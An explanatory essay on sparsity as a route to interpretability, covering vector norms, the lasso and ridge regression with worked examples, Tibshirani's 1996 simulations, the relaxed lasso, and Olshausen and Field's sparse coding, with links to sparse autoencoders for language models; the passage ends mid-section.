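# Sparsity as an interpretability principle, from the lasso to sparse dictionary learning

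## What sparsity is and why it was taken for readability

In statistics and machine learning, sparsity is the property of having few nonzero numbers. A formula that predicts house prices from 200 measurements is sparse if it ignores 190 of them by multiplying them by zero. Since the 1990s, researchers have treated sparsity as a way to make models interpretable, or understandable to people, reasoning that fewer numbers leave less to read. Two methods from 1996 gave the idea its modern form. The lasso fits a formula while setting many of its numbers to exactly zero, and sparse coding rebuilds each image from a few patterns chosen from a larger set. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to analyze the internal workings of language models, follow the same approach as sparse coding.

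Showing that a sparse answer is true of the data or the network does not show that a person can use it, or vice versa.

### Coefficients and activations

A linear model predicts a quantity by adding up weighted inputs. Here is an invented one for exam scores:

predicted score = 50 + 3 × (hours of study) + 0 × (height) + 0 × (shoe size) − 1 × (days absent)

The multipliers 3, 0, 0 and −1 are the coefficients. A student with five hours of study and two days absent gets 50 + 15 − 2 = 63, and the prediction doesn't require the student's shoe size. To fit such a model, a statistician chooses the coefficients that bring the predictions closest to a set of known scores, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. Fitting this way almost never yields an exact zero. Chance patterns in the data would give shoe size a small coefficient, say 0.04, and the reader would have to decide whether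 it meant anything.

A neural network chains together many weighted sums. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The weights act as coefficients and stay fixed after training, while the outputs change with every input. The vector of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its activation. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each token (a word or a piece of one) has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer updates. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes that vector as holding everything the model has computed about the token so far. People can seldom interpret its individual coordinates, perhaps because the network stores more properties than it has dimensions, a hypothesis called superposition.

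### Three measures of a vector

Coefficients and activations are both vectors, and the literature often uses three measures of a vector. L0 is the number of nonzero entries. L1 is the sum of the entries' absolute values. L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the vector's ordinary geometric length. For the exam coefficients (3, 0, 0, −1), L0 is 2, L1 is 3 + 1 = 4, and L2 is √(9 + 1), or about 3.16.

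| Vector | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, −1) | 2 | 4 | about 3.16 |
| (2, 2, 1, 1) | 4 | 6 | about 3.16 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The top two vectors have the same length, so L2 does not distinguish the sparse one from the dense one. L1 does, but a small L1 does not guarantee any zeros, as the bottom vector shows. L0, the number of nonzero entries, is not strictly a norm, because doubling a vector must double its norm but leaves the number of nonzeros unchanged, as Ryan Tibshirani points out in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*. A reader cares about L0, but researchers often penalise L1 when they fit a model because an L1 penalty also produces exact zeros and is far easier to compute with.

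### Where the zeros lie

Sparsity can mean that many of a model's weights are zero. The exam formula has only two nonzero coefficients besides its starting value of 50, so a teacher could write the whole model on a card and use it for every student.

A sparse code is a different object. It starts from a dictionary, a set of patterns or directions, and rebuilds each input as a weighted sum of a few of them. In symbols, an activation *a* with *d* numbers is approximated as

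*a* ≈ *Dz* + *b*

where the columns of *D* are the *m* dictionary entries, *b* is a constant offset, and *z* is the code, a list of *m* weights that are nearly all zero. Usually *m* is much larger than *d*, which makes the dictionary overcomplete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that classical sparse coding used the same template, with images or sounds where researchers now put a network's activations. The few nonzero entries of *z* differ from one input to the next. What is short is the description of each input, and the dictionary behind it can be as large as anyone cares to make it.

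A dictionary can be very large. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such dictionaries, lists one for a single layer of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B that has 1,048,576 entries and an average L0 of 107, so about one entry in 9,800 is active on a typical token. For Gemma 2's successor, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 entries with 30 to 60 active as suitable for most people. Such a code is like a short sentence in a language with a million words, because it is brief only for a reader who already knows what the entries mean.

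The short codes also add up to a long list for anyone who wants to follow the whole computation rather than one token at one layer. In one experiment, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used a dictionary at each of a model's 26 layers, with 425,984 entries in all, and compared the model's processing of an original text with its processing of an altered one. Between 10,700 and 31,100 entries per example differed in activity between the two.

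The connections in a network can also be sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in which, at the extreme, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Sparse weights serve a different aim here than in the exam formula. The networks may still have millions of nonzero weights, far too many to fit on a card, but each neuron has only a few connections, so a researcher can hope to trace one behaviour from neuron to neuron without following thousands of branches at every step. The traced part is called a circuit. Gao and colleagues use the number of connections in it as their main measure of interpretability, though they call circuit size "only a proxy".

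### Why few numbers seemed readable

Authors most readily justify sparsity by the limits of human memory. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write that sparsity is useful because people can handle only 7 ± 2 things at once, citing the psychologist George Miller for the figure. Miller's own account, in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), is more complicated.

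Part of Miller's paper concerned absolute judgment, in which a person names a single stimulus. Listeners asked to identify tones by number hardly ever confused two or three of them, but often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter added, listeners could reliably sort them into only about six classes. Another part concerned immediate memory, in which a person repeats back a list. Miller had expected the amount of information to set the limit in both tasks. If it did, a person who can recall seven decimal digits should recall only two or three random English words, since a word carries about three times as much information as a digit, but people recalled about five. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly constant number of chunks, or familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each contains.

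People can also learn to fit more into each chunk. The psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to rename groups of binary digits as single numbers, and came to repeat about 40 digits in a row, while his untrained subjects managed nine. Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven across such different tasks was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Later work has lowered the number. The psychologist Nelson Cowan's review *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) puts the capacity at three to five chunks and treats Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, prints an email in which Miller recalls knowing, when he wrote the original lecture, that one kind of memory span was only about four. The assessment of the limit is still debated, according to *Modelling Working Memory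 Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024), which compares a four-unit model with a seven-unit one.

This research did not study formulas, and it sets no limit on the number of coefficients. A doctor may take in "heart failure with kidney disease" as one chunk where a layperson takes in several, and a reader with the model on paper doesn't have to hold all of it in mind. The memory argument is strongest where practitioners must remember the model, as Rudin and colleagues say they must in parts of healthcare and criminal justice. They also give reasons that don't depend on the number seven, namely that a short model is easier to troubleshoot, to check for typing errors, and to use for working out what would happen if one input changed. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) observes that experiments are needed to determine how short is short enough.

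A second motive is the preference for simple hypotheses, which combines a claim about people with a claim about the world. The claim about people is that they like simple explanations. The same 2018 paper cites psychological work in which people favoured explanations that were both simple and probable, though Rudin and colleagues relay a warning that people resist accounts of complex matters that look too simple. The claim about the world is that few causes are at work. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, advise imposing sparsity when the practitioner believes that only a few signals drive the outcome. If that belief is correct, sparsity can improve the predictions as well as readability. If the outcome instead depends on hundreds of small influences, a sparse formula will leave most of them out, even though it is just as easy to read.

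People also hope that a reader can name each remaining part by itself. This is easy in the exam formula because "hours of study" had a meaning before the formula was fitted. Rudin and colleagues point out that much depends on the inputs having such a meaning. Sparsity is usually part of what interpretability means for tables of meaningful measurements, but generally not for photographs. They ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it uses only a few pixels.

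The parts of a network have no labels, so whether sparsity makes them readable has to be tested. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off single nonzero weights in four small transformers and recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, and the researchers tested the best rule on new text. About 15% and 10% of the sampled weights passed in the two sparse networks, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the two dense ones. Sparsity made a large difference, but more than eight in ten of the sampled weights in the sparse networks still had no reliable short description. Some of those may have a meaning that the method missed.

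### Simulating, naming and being right

Much of the confusion about sparsity comes from the word "understand". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished two senses of the word that researchers still use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, sorts its candidate models by them.

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can work out a model's output from its input and its description. In Lipton's strict version, a person must be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. A lasso model with six coefficients is easier to simulate than a dense one with six hundred, and simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a large enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lage, Chen and colleagues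 (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, make the same point about rule sets, noting that 5,000 rules are much harder to simulate than five. They also test simulatability by giving a person the model and an input and asking for the output.

Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A decision tree branch that reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this requirement. A model can be simulatable without being decomposable, or decomposable without being simulatable. A person can work through a formula with two coefficients on anonymous inputs called *x*17 and *x*52 by hand and still have no idea what it is about. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary might, at best, have a good name for every one of its million entries, yet no person could simulate it, because finding out which hundred are active takes a calculation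 across all of them. Lipton noticed a milder case in decision trees, where the path for one input can be short while the tree is huge, and suggested that simulatability may need separate definitions for the size of the model and for the work of a single prediction.

A person can have both and still be wrong about what drives the outcome. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk in which the coefficient for vaccination changes sign depending on which other inputs the model includes. To use invented numbers, suppose 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated. Among the old, 15% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu; among the young, 3% and 4% do. The vaccinated do better in both groups, but most of them are old, so overall 12.6% of the vaccinated catch flu, compared with 7.2% of the unvaccinated. A linear model with vaccination as its only input gives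 it a coefficient of +5.4 percentage points. Adding age group as a second input changes that coefficient to −3. The one-input model is sparser and easier to simulate and put into words, but anyone who took its coefficient for the effect of the vaccine would get the direction wrong.

Murdoch and colleagues distinguish "predictive accuracy", how well a model captures the relationships in the data, from "descriptive accuracy", how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. A short linear formula is descriptively accurate almost automatically, because the formula is the model, so the main doubt is whether it captures the relationships in the data. They advise against interpreting coefficients at all if small changes to the data alter which ones are nonzero. With a sparse autoencoder, the main doubt is about descriptive accuracy, because the autoencoder is a second model fitted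 to the activations of the first. Its code can be short, with a plausible name for every active entry, and still misdescribe the original network.

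## The lasso builds variable selection into the fit, 1996

In the early 1990s, a statistician who wanted a short linear model usually chose the predictors (the input variables) first and then estimated their coefficients. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) did both in one calculation. Tibshirani objected that ordinary least squares, the standard method of minimising the squared errors, gives coefficients that can vary widely from one sample to the next, which leads to poor predictions. He also objected that it gives every predictor a coefficient, when an analyst with many predictors would often rather know which few have the strongest effects.

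### Subset selection and ridge regression

Statisticians already had a tool for each complaint. Best subset selection finds the combination of predictors of a given size that best fits the data. The resulting formulas are short but unstable. Each predictor is either in or out, so a small change in the data can swap one for another and produce a very different formula. The number of subsets also grows quickly, from 256 with eight predictors to more than a billion with 30, and Tibshirani noted that people generally considered the method impractical beyond 30 predictors.

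Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard introduced in 1970, keeps every predictor and penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. It helps most when predictors are correlated. Suppose the exam model had two records of each student's study time, a diary and a phone app, which nearly always agree. Coefficients of 1.5 and 1.5 then give almost the same predictions as 11.5 and −8.5, and which pair least squares returns depends on chance. The University of Helsinki's *HDS6 penalized regression* describes this problem, where a large positive coefficient and a large negative one cancel out, as a main motivation for ridge. Even a light penalty favours the first pair, because its squares add up to 4.5 and those of the second add up to 204.5. But ridge almost never makes a coefficient exactly zero, so the formula keeps all its terms.

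### From squares to absolute values

The lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", penalises the sum of the absolute values instead. For *N* cases with outcomes *y*ᵢ and predictors *x*ᵢⱼ, it chooses a constant α and coefficients βⱼ to

minimise Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − α − Σⱼ βⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ)² subject to Σⱼ |βⱼ| ≤ *t*

The analyst first rescales the predictors to have the same spread. Otherwise, a length measured in millimetres would have a coefficient a thousand times smaller than the same length in metres, and so a smaller penalty. The number *t* limits the L1 size of the coefficients. If *t* is at least as large as the L1 size of the least-squares coefficients, the limit has no effect. Setting *t* to half that size has roughly the same effect as finding the best subset with half the predictors, according to Tibshirani.

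Most software solves an equivalent problem with a penalty in place of the limit:

minimise Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − α − Σⱼ βⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Every solution of one form is also a solution of the other for some value of λ or *t*. A larger λ corresponds to a smaller budget *t*.

Geophysicists had used L1 methods since the 1970s, for example to recover a few sharp underground reflections from blurred seismic recordings. Tibshirani said the lasso was motivated by Leo Breiman's non-negative garrote of 1993, which multiplies each least-squares coefficient by a factor of zero or more and caps the sum of the factors. The garrote therefore works poorly when the least-squares coefficients are poor, as they can be with many correlated predictors, whereas the lasso does not use them. Chen and Donoho were meanwhile developing basis pursuit, which rebuilds a signal from an overcomplete dictionary of waveforms using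 the weights with the smallest L1 norm.

Frank and Friedman had also proposed, in 1993, a family of penalties that raise each |βⱼ| to a power *q*. Ridge has *q* = 2, the lasso has *q* = 1, and subset selection is the limit as *q* falls to zero. Tibshirani pointed out that 1 is the smallest power for which the allowed region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed points stays inside it. Below 1, a search can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The lasso is the closest member of this family to subset selection that avoids this problem.

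### Soft thresholding

When the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, each coefficient can be worked out separately. If *b* is the least-squares value of one coefficient, the lasso picks the β that minimises

(β − *b*)² + λ|β|

For a positive β, the slope of this expression is 2(β − *b*) + λ, which is zero at β = *b* − λ/2. This solution is positive only if *b* is larger than λ/2. If *b* is positive but smaller, the slope is already positive at zero, so increasing β from zero increases the total, and the minimum is at exactly zero. The same argument holds for negative *b* with the signs reversed. The lasso therefore moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/2, and any coefficient that would cross zero stops there. Statisticians call this soft thresholding.

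With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the lasso changes least-squares coefficients of 3.0, −1.2 and 0.4 to 2.5, −0.7 and 0. For the last coefficient, the squared error plus the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 at zero and 0.3² + 0.1 = 0.19 at 0.1. Ridge instead divides every coefficient by 1 + λ, while hard selection leaves coefficients above the threshold in absolute value unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

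| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.0 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Lasso, threshold 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 0.27 |
| Hard selection, threshold 0.5 | 3.0 | −1.2 | 0 |

Ridge produces no zeros because shrinking an already small coefficient barely lowers its penalty. Moving a coefficient from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces ridge's squared penalty by only 0.0003λ, but it reduces the lasso's absolute penalty by 0.01λ, as much as moving from 3.00 to 2.99 does. Because the lasso's penalty falls at the same rate for large and small coefficients, the lasso also takes 0.5 off the coefficient of 3.0, even though that coefficient is too large to be mistaken for noise.

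Donoho and Johnstone had already used soft thresholding to remove noise from signals. They compared it with an ideal selection based on which true coefficients are larger than the noise, information that isn't available in practice. They showed that the expected squared error of soft thresholding is larger by at most a factor of roughly twice the logarithm of the number of coefficients. Tibshirani took this as some support for the lasso, but added that the important differences between methods tend to appear with correlated predictors, where such theorems are harder to prove.

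### Corners and priors

An example with two coefficients shows why the lasso produces zeros. Suppose least squares gives 3 and 1 for two uncorrelated predictors, and the analyst sets the budget *t* to 1.5. The allowed pairs fill a diamond with corners on the axes, at (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and their negatives. Squared error grows with distance from (3, 1), so the lasso solution is the nearest point of the diamond, which is the corner (1.5, 0). Ridge uses a disc instead, and if its radius is 1.5, the nearest point is about (1.42, 0.47). The ridge solution would lie on an axis only if the least-squares point already did.

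The lasso solution can also lie on a side of the diamond, where both predictors stay in the model. With a budget of 3, for example, the solution is (2.5, 0.5). When predictors are correlated, the circles of equal error around the least-squares point become tilted ellipses, which can still touch the diamond first at a corner. With three or more correlated predictors, the lasso can give a coefficient the opposite sign from its least-squares value.

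Tibshirani also described the lasso as a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing which coefficients are plausible before seeing the data. The lasso returns the most probable set of coefficients if each has a double-exponential prior, with density proportional to exp(−|β|/τ) for some constant τ. Ridge corresponds to a normal prior. The double-exponential has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails than the normal, so it favours coefficients that are either very small or large. But it is a continuous distribution, so it assigns no probability to a coefficient being exactly zero. The zeros arise because the lasso returns the highest point of the distribution that results from combining the prior with the data. The average of that distribution would contain no exact zeros. An exact zero in a lasso formula is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that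 the true coefficient is zero.

### The path of solutions

An analyst rarely knows the right budget in advance, so it helps to see the solutions for all of them. In the three-coefficient example, a threshold above 3.0 leaves the model empty. As the threshold falls, the first predictor enters at 3.0, the second at 1.2, when the first coefficient has grown to 1.8, and the third at 0.4. Plotted against the threshold, each coefficient follows a straight line from the point where its predictor enters.

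Efron, Hastie and colleagues (2004), in *Least Angle Regression*, found a fast way to compute this path when the predictors are correlated. Their procedure starts with all coefficients at zero and picks the predictor most correlated with the outcome. It increases that predictor's coefficient until another predictor is equally correlated with the residual, the part of the outcome not yet explained. It then changes both coefficients, keeping the two correlations equal as they fall, until a third predictor has the same correlation, and so on. To produce the lasso path, it must also drop any predictor whose coefficient returns to zero. The full path takes about as much computing as one least-squares fit. Osborne, Presnell and Turlach had published a closely related method in 2000.

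Efron and colleagues illustrated the path with data on 442 diabetes patients, using ten predictors of how far the disease had progressed a year later. The budget ranged from 0 to 3,460, where the lasso gives the same fit as least squares. At 1,000, the model had four predictors: body mass index, blood pressure and two blood serum measurements. If that model predicted well enough, they wrote, the statisticians could report those four as the important ones.

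The result is a sequence of models, from the shortest to the fullest, and the analyst usually chooses among them by cross-validation. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts, fits the lasso on four, measures its errors on the fifth, repeats this with each part held out in turn, and picks the budget with the lowest average error. The length of the formula therefore depends entirely on prediction, and the analyst gets 40 predictors rather than six even if 40 forecast only slightly better.

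Fast computation made the lasso practical for large problems. glmnet, a free package that Friedman, Hastie, Tibshirani and others have maintained since 2008, adjusts one coefficient at a time by soft-thresholding and starts the fit for each value of λ from the solution for the previous value. It computes solutions for 100 values of λ in under a hundredth of a second on a laptop, with 500 cases and 100 predictors, according to *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017).

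### What the 1996 paper tested

Tibshirani's main example with real data came from men about to have their prostates removed. He predicted the logarithm of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, from eight clinical measurements. With the budget at 44% of the least-squares size, the lasso kept the same three measurements as best subset selection: cancer volume (coefficient 0.56), invasion of the seminal vesicles (0.16) and prostate weight (0.10).

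He then used the bootstrap to check how much the coefficients would vary. He created artificial data sets by drawing residuals from the original fit with replacement and reassigning them among the patients, then refit the model to each. Over 200 refits, the central 90% of values excluded zero for only two predictors, cancer volume and seminal vesicle invasion. The interval for prostate weight included zero, but the published formula presents it no differently from the other two. The paper also gives a quick formula for the coefficients' standard errors, but Tibshirani acknowledged that it assigns every omitted predictor an error of exactly zero, as if there were no uncertainty about leaving it out.

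Simulations allow a firmer test because the true coefficients are known. Tibshirani ran four, comparing how far the predictions of the lasso and its rivals fell from those of the true model. The table gives median squared errors, with the lasso's budget set by a quick approximation to cross-validation.

| True coefficients | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso | Garrote | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
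| 1. Three of 8 nonzero | 2.79 | 3.21 | 1.93 | 2.29 | 2.44 |
| 2. All 8 equal to 0.85 | 6.50 | 2.30 | 4.87 | 7.40 | 9.05 |
| 3. One of 8 nonzero | 2.89 | 3.53 | 1.02 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 4. Twenty of 40 nonzero | 137.3 | 57.4 | 64.9 | 94.8 | not run |

The lasso came first only in simulation 1, but it was the only method that beat least squares in all four simulations. Ridge did worse than least squares in simulation 1, which does not quite match Tibshirani's summary. The summary ranks ridge second for a moderate number of moderate-sized effects, and simulation 1 is the case closest to that description.

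Simulation 1 also shows how well each method found the right predictors. The true coefficients were 3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and each data set had only 20 cases. The lasso selected exactly the three real predictors 2.5% of the time, compared with 24% for best subset selection. But it included all three, with or without others, 95.5% of the time, compared with 53.5% for subset selection. The lasso kept 5.6 predictors on average, usually including two or three that had no effect. Subset selection kept 3.2, close to the right number, but often the wrong ones or too few. In a fifth of the data sets it selected only two of the three real predictors, and in almost a tenth only one.

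In this simulation, the lasso's formula is nearly always wrong as a list of causes but nearly always safe to use for ruling predictors out. In *Proposing the vote of thanks*, a response to Tibshirani's later retrospective on the method, Peter Bühlmann suggested on theoretical grounds that the second "s" in "lasso" should stand for "screening" instead of "selection". The lasso finds exactly the right predictors only under demanding conditions, which statisticians did not work out until the following decade.

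In simulation 2, all eight predictors had the same small effect. Ridge regression had the lowest error, less than half the lasso's. On average, the lasso wrongly set 2.3 of the eight coefficients to zero, and subset selection wrongly removed 5.2. Both methods gave formulas that were shorter than the true one, and their wrong zeros looked just like the correct zeros in simulation 3.

The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the rest, was also unusually high in these tests. By Tibshirani's own figures, it exceeded 2 in three of the four 1996 simulations, and Hastie and colleagues consider ratios above 2 rare in many practical applications. In their much larger set of simulations, best subset selection generally predicted better when the ratio was high and the lasso when it was low. The 1996 comparisons may therefore have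 somewhat disadvantaged the lasso.

### Shrinkage and the relaxed lasso

The lasso does better in noisy data because it shrinks every coefficient towards zero. This shrinkage makes the fit less sensitive to chance, which improves prediction when the data are noisy, but it also underestimates the coefficients that survive, which can mislead a person reading them. In the prostate data, least squares on the three chosen predictors gives 0.65 for cancer volume, 0.28 for seminal vesicle invasion and 0.25 for prostate weight. The lasso gives 0.56, 0.16 and 0.10, so a reader would think prostate weight less than half as important as they would from the least squares fit.

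The effect was larger when Tibshirani used the lasso with logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to model a spinal deformity in 83 patients. The lasso kept four of six terms. The coefficient for the starting vertebra was −2.28 in the ordinary fit and −0.48 in the lasso fit. Some of that change comes from removing other terms, but backward elimination, which removes terms without shrinking the rest, dropped one term and left the coefficient at −2.28.

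Shrinkage also helps to explain the extra predictors in simulation 1. A λ large enough to remove all the irrelevant predictors also shrinks the coefficients of the real ones by the same large amount, which makes the predictions worse. Cross-validation therefore selects a smaller λ, which leaves some irrelevant predictors in the model.

Nicolai Meinshausen proposed the relaxed lasso in 2007 to separate the two jobs, with one penalty for choosing the predictors and another for estimating their coefficients. He describes the models as often sparser, with similar or slightly better predictions when there are many predictors. Hastie and colleagues use a simpler version. They run the lasso, refit the chosen predictors by least squares, and blend the two sets of coefficients:

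β(relaxed) = γ β(lasso) + (1 − γ) β(least squares on the chosen predictors)

γ ranges from 1, which gives the ordinary lasso, to 0, which removes the shrinkage completely. With γ = 0.5, the prostate coefficients would be about 0.61, 0.22 and 0.18. In simulations by Hastie and colleagues, this estimator performed best overall. It was about as accurate as the lasso when the data were noisy, and about as accurate as best subset selection when there was little noise. The glmnet package has included it since 2019.

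Refitting corrects the sizes of the coefficients but cannot bring back a predictor that the lasso dropped at that λ. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) makes this objection to the relaxed lasso, which it says inherits the lasso's weaknesses in choosing variables. The first sparse autoencoders for language models, which also used an L1 penalty, have the same underestimation problem.

### The bet on sparsity

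After Simulation 2, one might ask why an analyst should assume that most coefficients are zero. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman answered in a 2001 textbook with an argument they called the "bet on sparsity". If the truth is sparse, L1 methods can estimate it efficiently. If it is dense, with many coefficients that matter, no method can recover it without a large amount of data for each one. An analyst may therefore as well use a method that works in the sparse case.

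That argument is persuasive if the aim is to recover the true coefficients, but weaker if the aim is to predict. No method could have estimated eight small coefficients accurately from the 20 noisy cases in simulation 2. Ridge still predicted far better than the lasso there, so an analyst who wrongly bets on sparsity gives up predictive accuracy.

The argument also depends on the truth being sparse "in some basis", as Tibshirani puts it in a later essay, meaning in terms of some set of variables. The lasso can select only from the variables in the data, which may not be that set. For example, if an outcome depends on the average of 50 measurements, it depends on a single quantity, but a formula in the original measurements needs 50 coefficients.

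Andrew Gelman (2013), a statistician who works mostly on social science, replied to that essay that in his problems no coefficient is zero. His example was surveys that ask people how many others they know in various groups. Age, sex and location all affect the answers, and the effect of each varies with the others, so with enough data every interaction would prove nonzero. A commenter objected that many such effects must be small enough to treat as zero. Gelman agreed that some were small but said that in his work effects range continuously, with no gap between a few large ones and many tiny ones. On this view there is no short list of nonzero effects for the lasso to find, and the length of the list it produces depends on the sample size.

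Gelman nevertheless uses sparse models. They can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable, he wrote, and none of these advantages requires the world to be sparse. This is a better defence of short formulas than the bet, because it does not present the zeros as discoveries. But it depends on readers understanding short formulas better, which researchers writing about the lasso mostly assumed. Tibshirani wrote in his abstract that the method produces exact zeros "and hence gives interpretable models". The publisher's description of *Statistical Learning with Sparsity*, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright, uses "therefore" to make the same inference.

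Tibshirani said that his comparisons concerned prediction accuracy, and he listed interpretability as a separate advantage over ridge regression. He did not test any of the formulas on readers or set a standard for how short a formula had to be. In simulation 1, the model the lasso returned most often kept seven of the eight predictors.

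## Sparse coding learns the parts as well as their weights, 1996 to 2006

The lasso chooses among variables that are already named, such as "hours of study" in the exam formula. In a photograph, the only given variables are the brightnesses of the pixels, and no short list of pixels describes a tree. Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated the variables as unknown too. Its method, sparse coding, learns the dictionary of patterns as well as the code for each image.

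For a single image, sparse coding resembles a lasso regression in which the pixel values are the outcome, the dictionary entries are the predictors, and the code is the set of coefficients. Unlike the lasso, which fits one set of coefficients to a fixed table of predictors, sparse coding fits a separate code to every image and also learns the predictors. The entries have no meaning in advance, so someone must look at them afterwards and decide what they depict.

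### A theory of the visual cortex

Olshausen and Field wanted to explain the brain, and the readable patterns were a by-product. Simple cells, neurons in the first cortical area to process vision, each respond to lines or edges of a certain angle and fineness within a small region of the visual field. Physiologists had described these responses well, but no learning method had yet produced a full set of them from natural images.

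The idea that the brain might use a sparse code goes back to Barlow's *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961). Barlow proposed that the stations along a sensory pathway recode messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. Under his simplifying assumptions, an efficient station uses few nerve impulses for common events and more for rare ones.

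Barlow illustrated this with two input fibres, A and B, where B hardly ever fires without A. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1,000 moments neither fires in 900, both fire in 60, A fires alone in 38, and B fires alone in 2. Passing the signals on unchanged takes 160 impulses. The economical code uses no impulses in the most common case, two in the rarest, and one in each of the others, for a total of 102. One of its two output fibres fires whenever exactly one of A and B is active, so its activity depends on both inputs. Barlow predicted that outputs would often correspond to complex features of this kind. His principle therefore did not guarantee that an economical code would be easy to read.

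Barlow also speculated, "for entertainment only", that at the highest level of the brain a very few neurons, or even one, might represent everything a person senses at a given instant. He compared this to a writer who evokes a complex scene with a few words from a vocabulary of about ten thousand, except that the brain's vocabulary would be a million cells.

Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, tied the idea to measurements of real images. He measured sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when most values lie near zero and a few lie far from it. Across 55 natural scenes, the code's kurtosis peaked when the units' bandwidth, the range of detail to which each unit responds, matched that of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. This showed that cells like those in the cortex would respond sparsely to natural scenes, but it left open whether a search for sparse responses would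 lead to such cells.

### Alternating between the code and the dictionary

Olshausen and Field expressed the search as a cost to minimise. For an image patch *x*, a dictionary *D* and a code *z*, the cost is

*E* = Σ (*x* − *Dz*)² + λ Σⱼ *S*(*z*ⱼ/σ)

The first sum runs over the pixels and measures the error in rebuilding the patch from the code. The second runs over the entries of the code and penalizes their activity, with σ as a scaling constant and λ setting the strength of the penalty. They tried |*z*|, log(1 + *z*²) and −exp(−*z*²) for *S* and got similar results with all three.

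With |*z*| as the penalty and a fixed dictionary, this is the penalised form of the lasso. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, noted that it is also formally equivalent to the version of basis pursuit for noisy signals. The main 1996 experiment instead used log(1 + *z*²), which is flat at zero, like ridge regression's penalty. Most weights in those codes were therefore close to zero but not exactly zero, so the codes were sparse only in a looser sense than L0.

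The algorithm starts from random patterns and alternates between two steps. With the dictionary fixed, it finds the code that minimises the cost for each patch. It then holds the codes fixed and moves every dictionary entry a little in the direction that reduces the remaining error. The change to entry *j* is

Δ*d*ⱼ = η × average of *z*ⱼ(*x* − *Dz*)

where η is a small step size. An entry changes most in response to patches that use it heavily and that the dictionary still rebuilds badly.

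A two-pixel example shows the effect. The patch is (1, 0), the dictionary has the single entry (0.8, 0.6), and the L1 penalty has λ = 0.2. The best weight without a penalty is 0.8, and soft thresholding lowers it to 0.7. The reconstruction is then (0.56, 0.42), which leaves an error of (0.44, −0.42). With a step size of 0.5, the entry moves to about (0.95, 0.45). Rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.90, 0.43), which is closer to the patch's direction than the original entry was.

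The rescaling is needed because doubling an entry and halving its weight leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 penalty on that weight. Without some control on length, the entries would grow and the weights would shrink towards zero, with no improvement in the reconstruction. Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of each entry to keep the variance of its weights constant.

With the L1 penalty, each step is a convex problem on its own, but the combined problem is not, so different random starts can lead to different dictionaries. Statisticians and computer scientists only later proved under what conditions a single correct answer exists and an algorithm can find it.

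### How sparsity chooses the axes

A penalty on the code can determine the directions of the dictionary entries. Suppose every input has one of two causes, so all inputs lie at (1, 0) or (0, 1). An aligned dictionary has its entries at those two points. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees has entries at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both rebuild every input perfectly, but the code for (1, 0) is (1, 0) in the aligned dictionary and (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated one.

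| Cost of the code for (1, 0) | Aligned | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of log(1 + *z*²) | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 |

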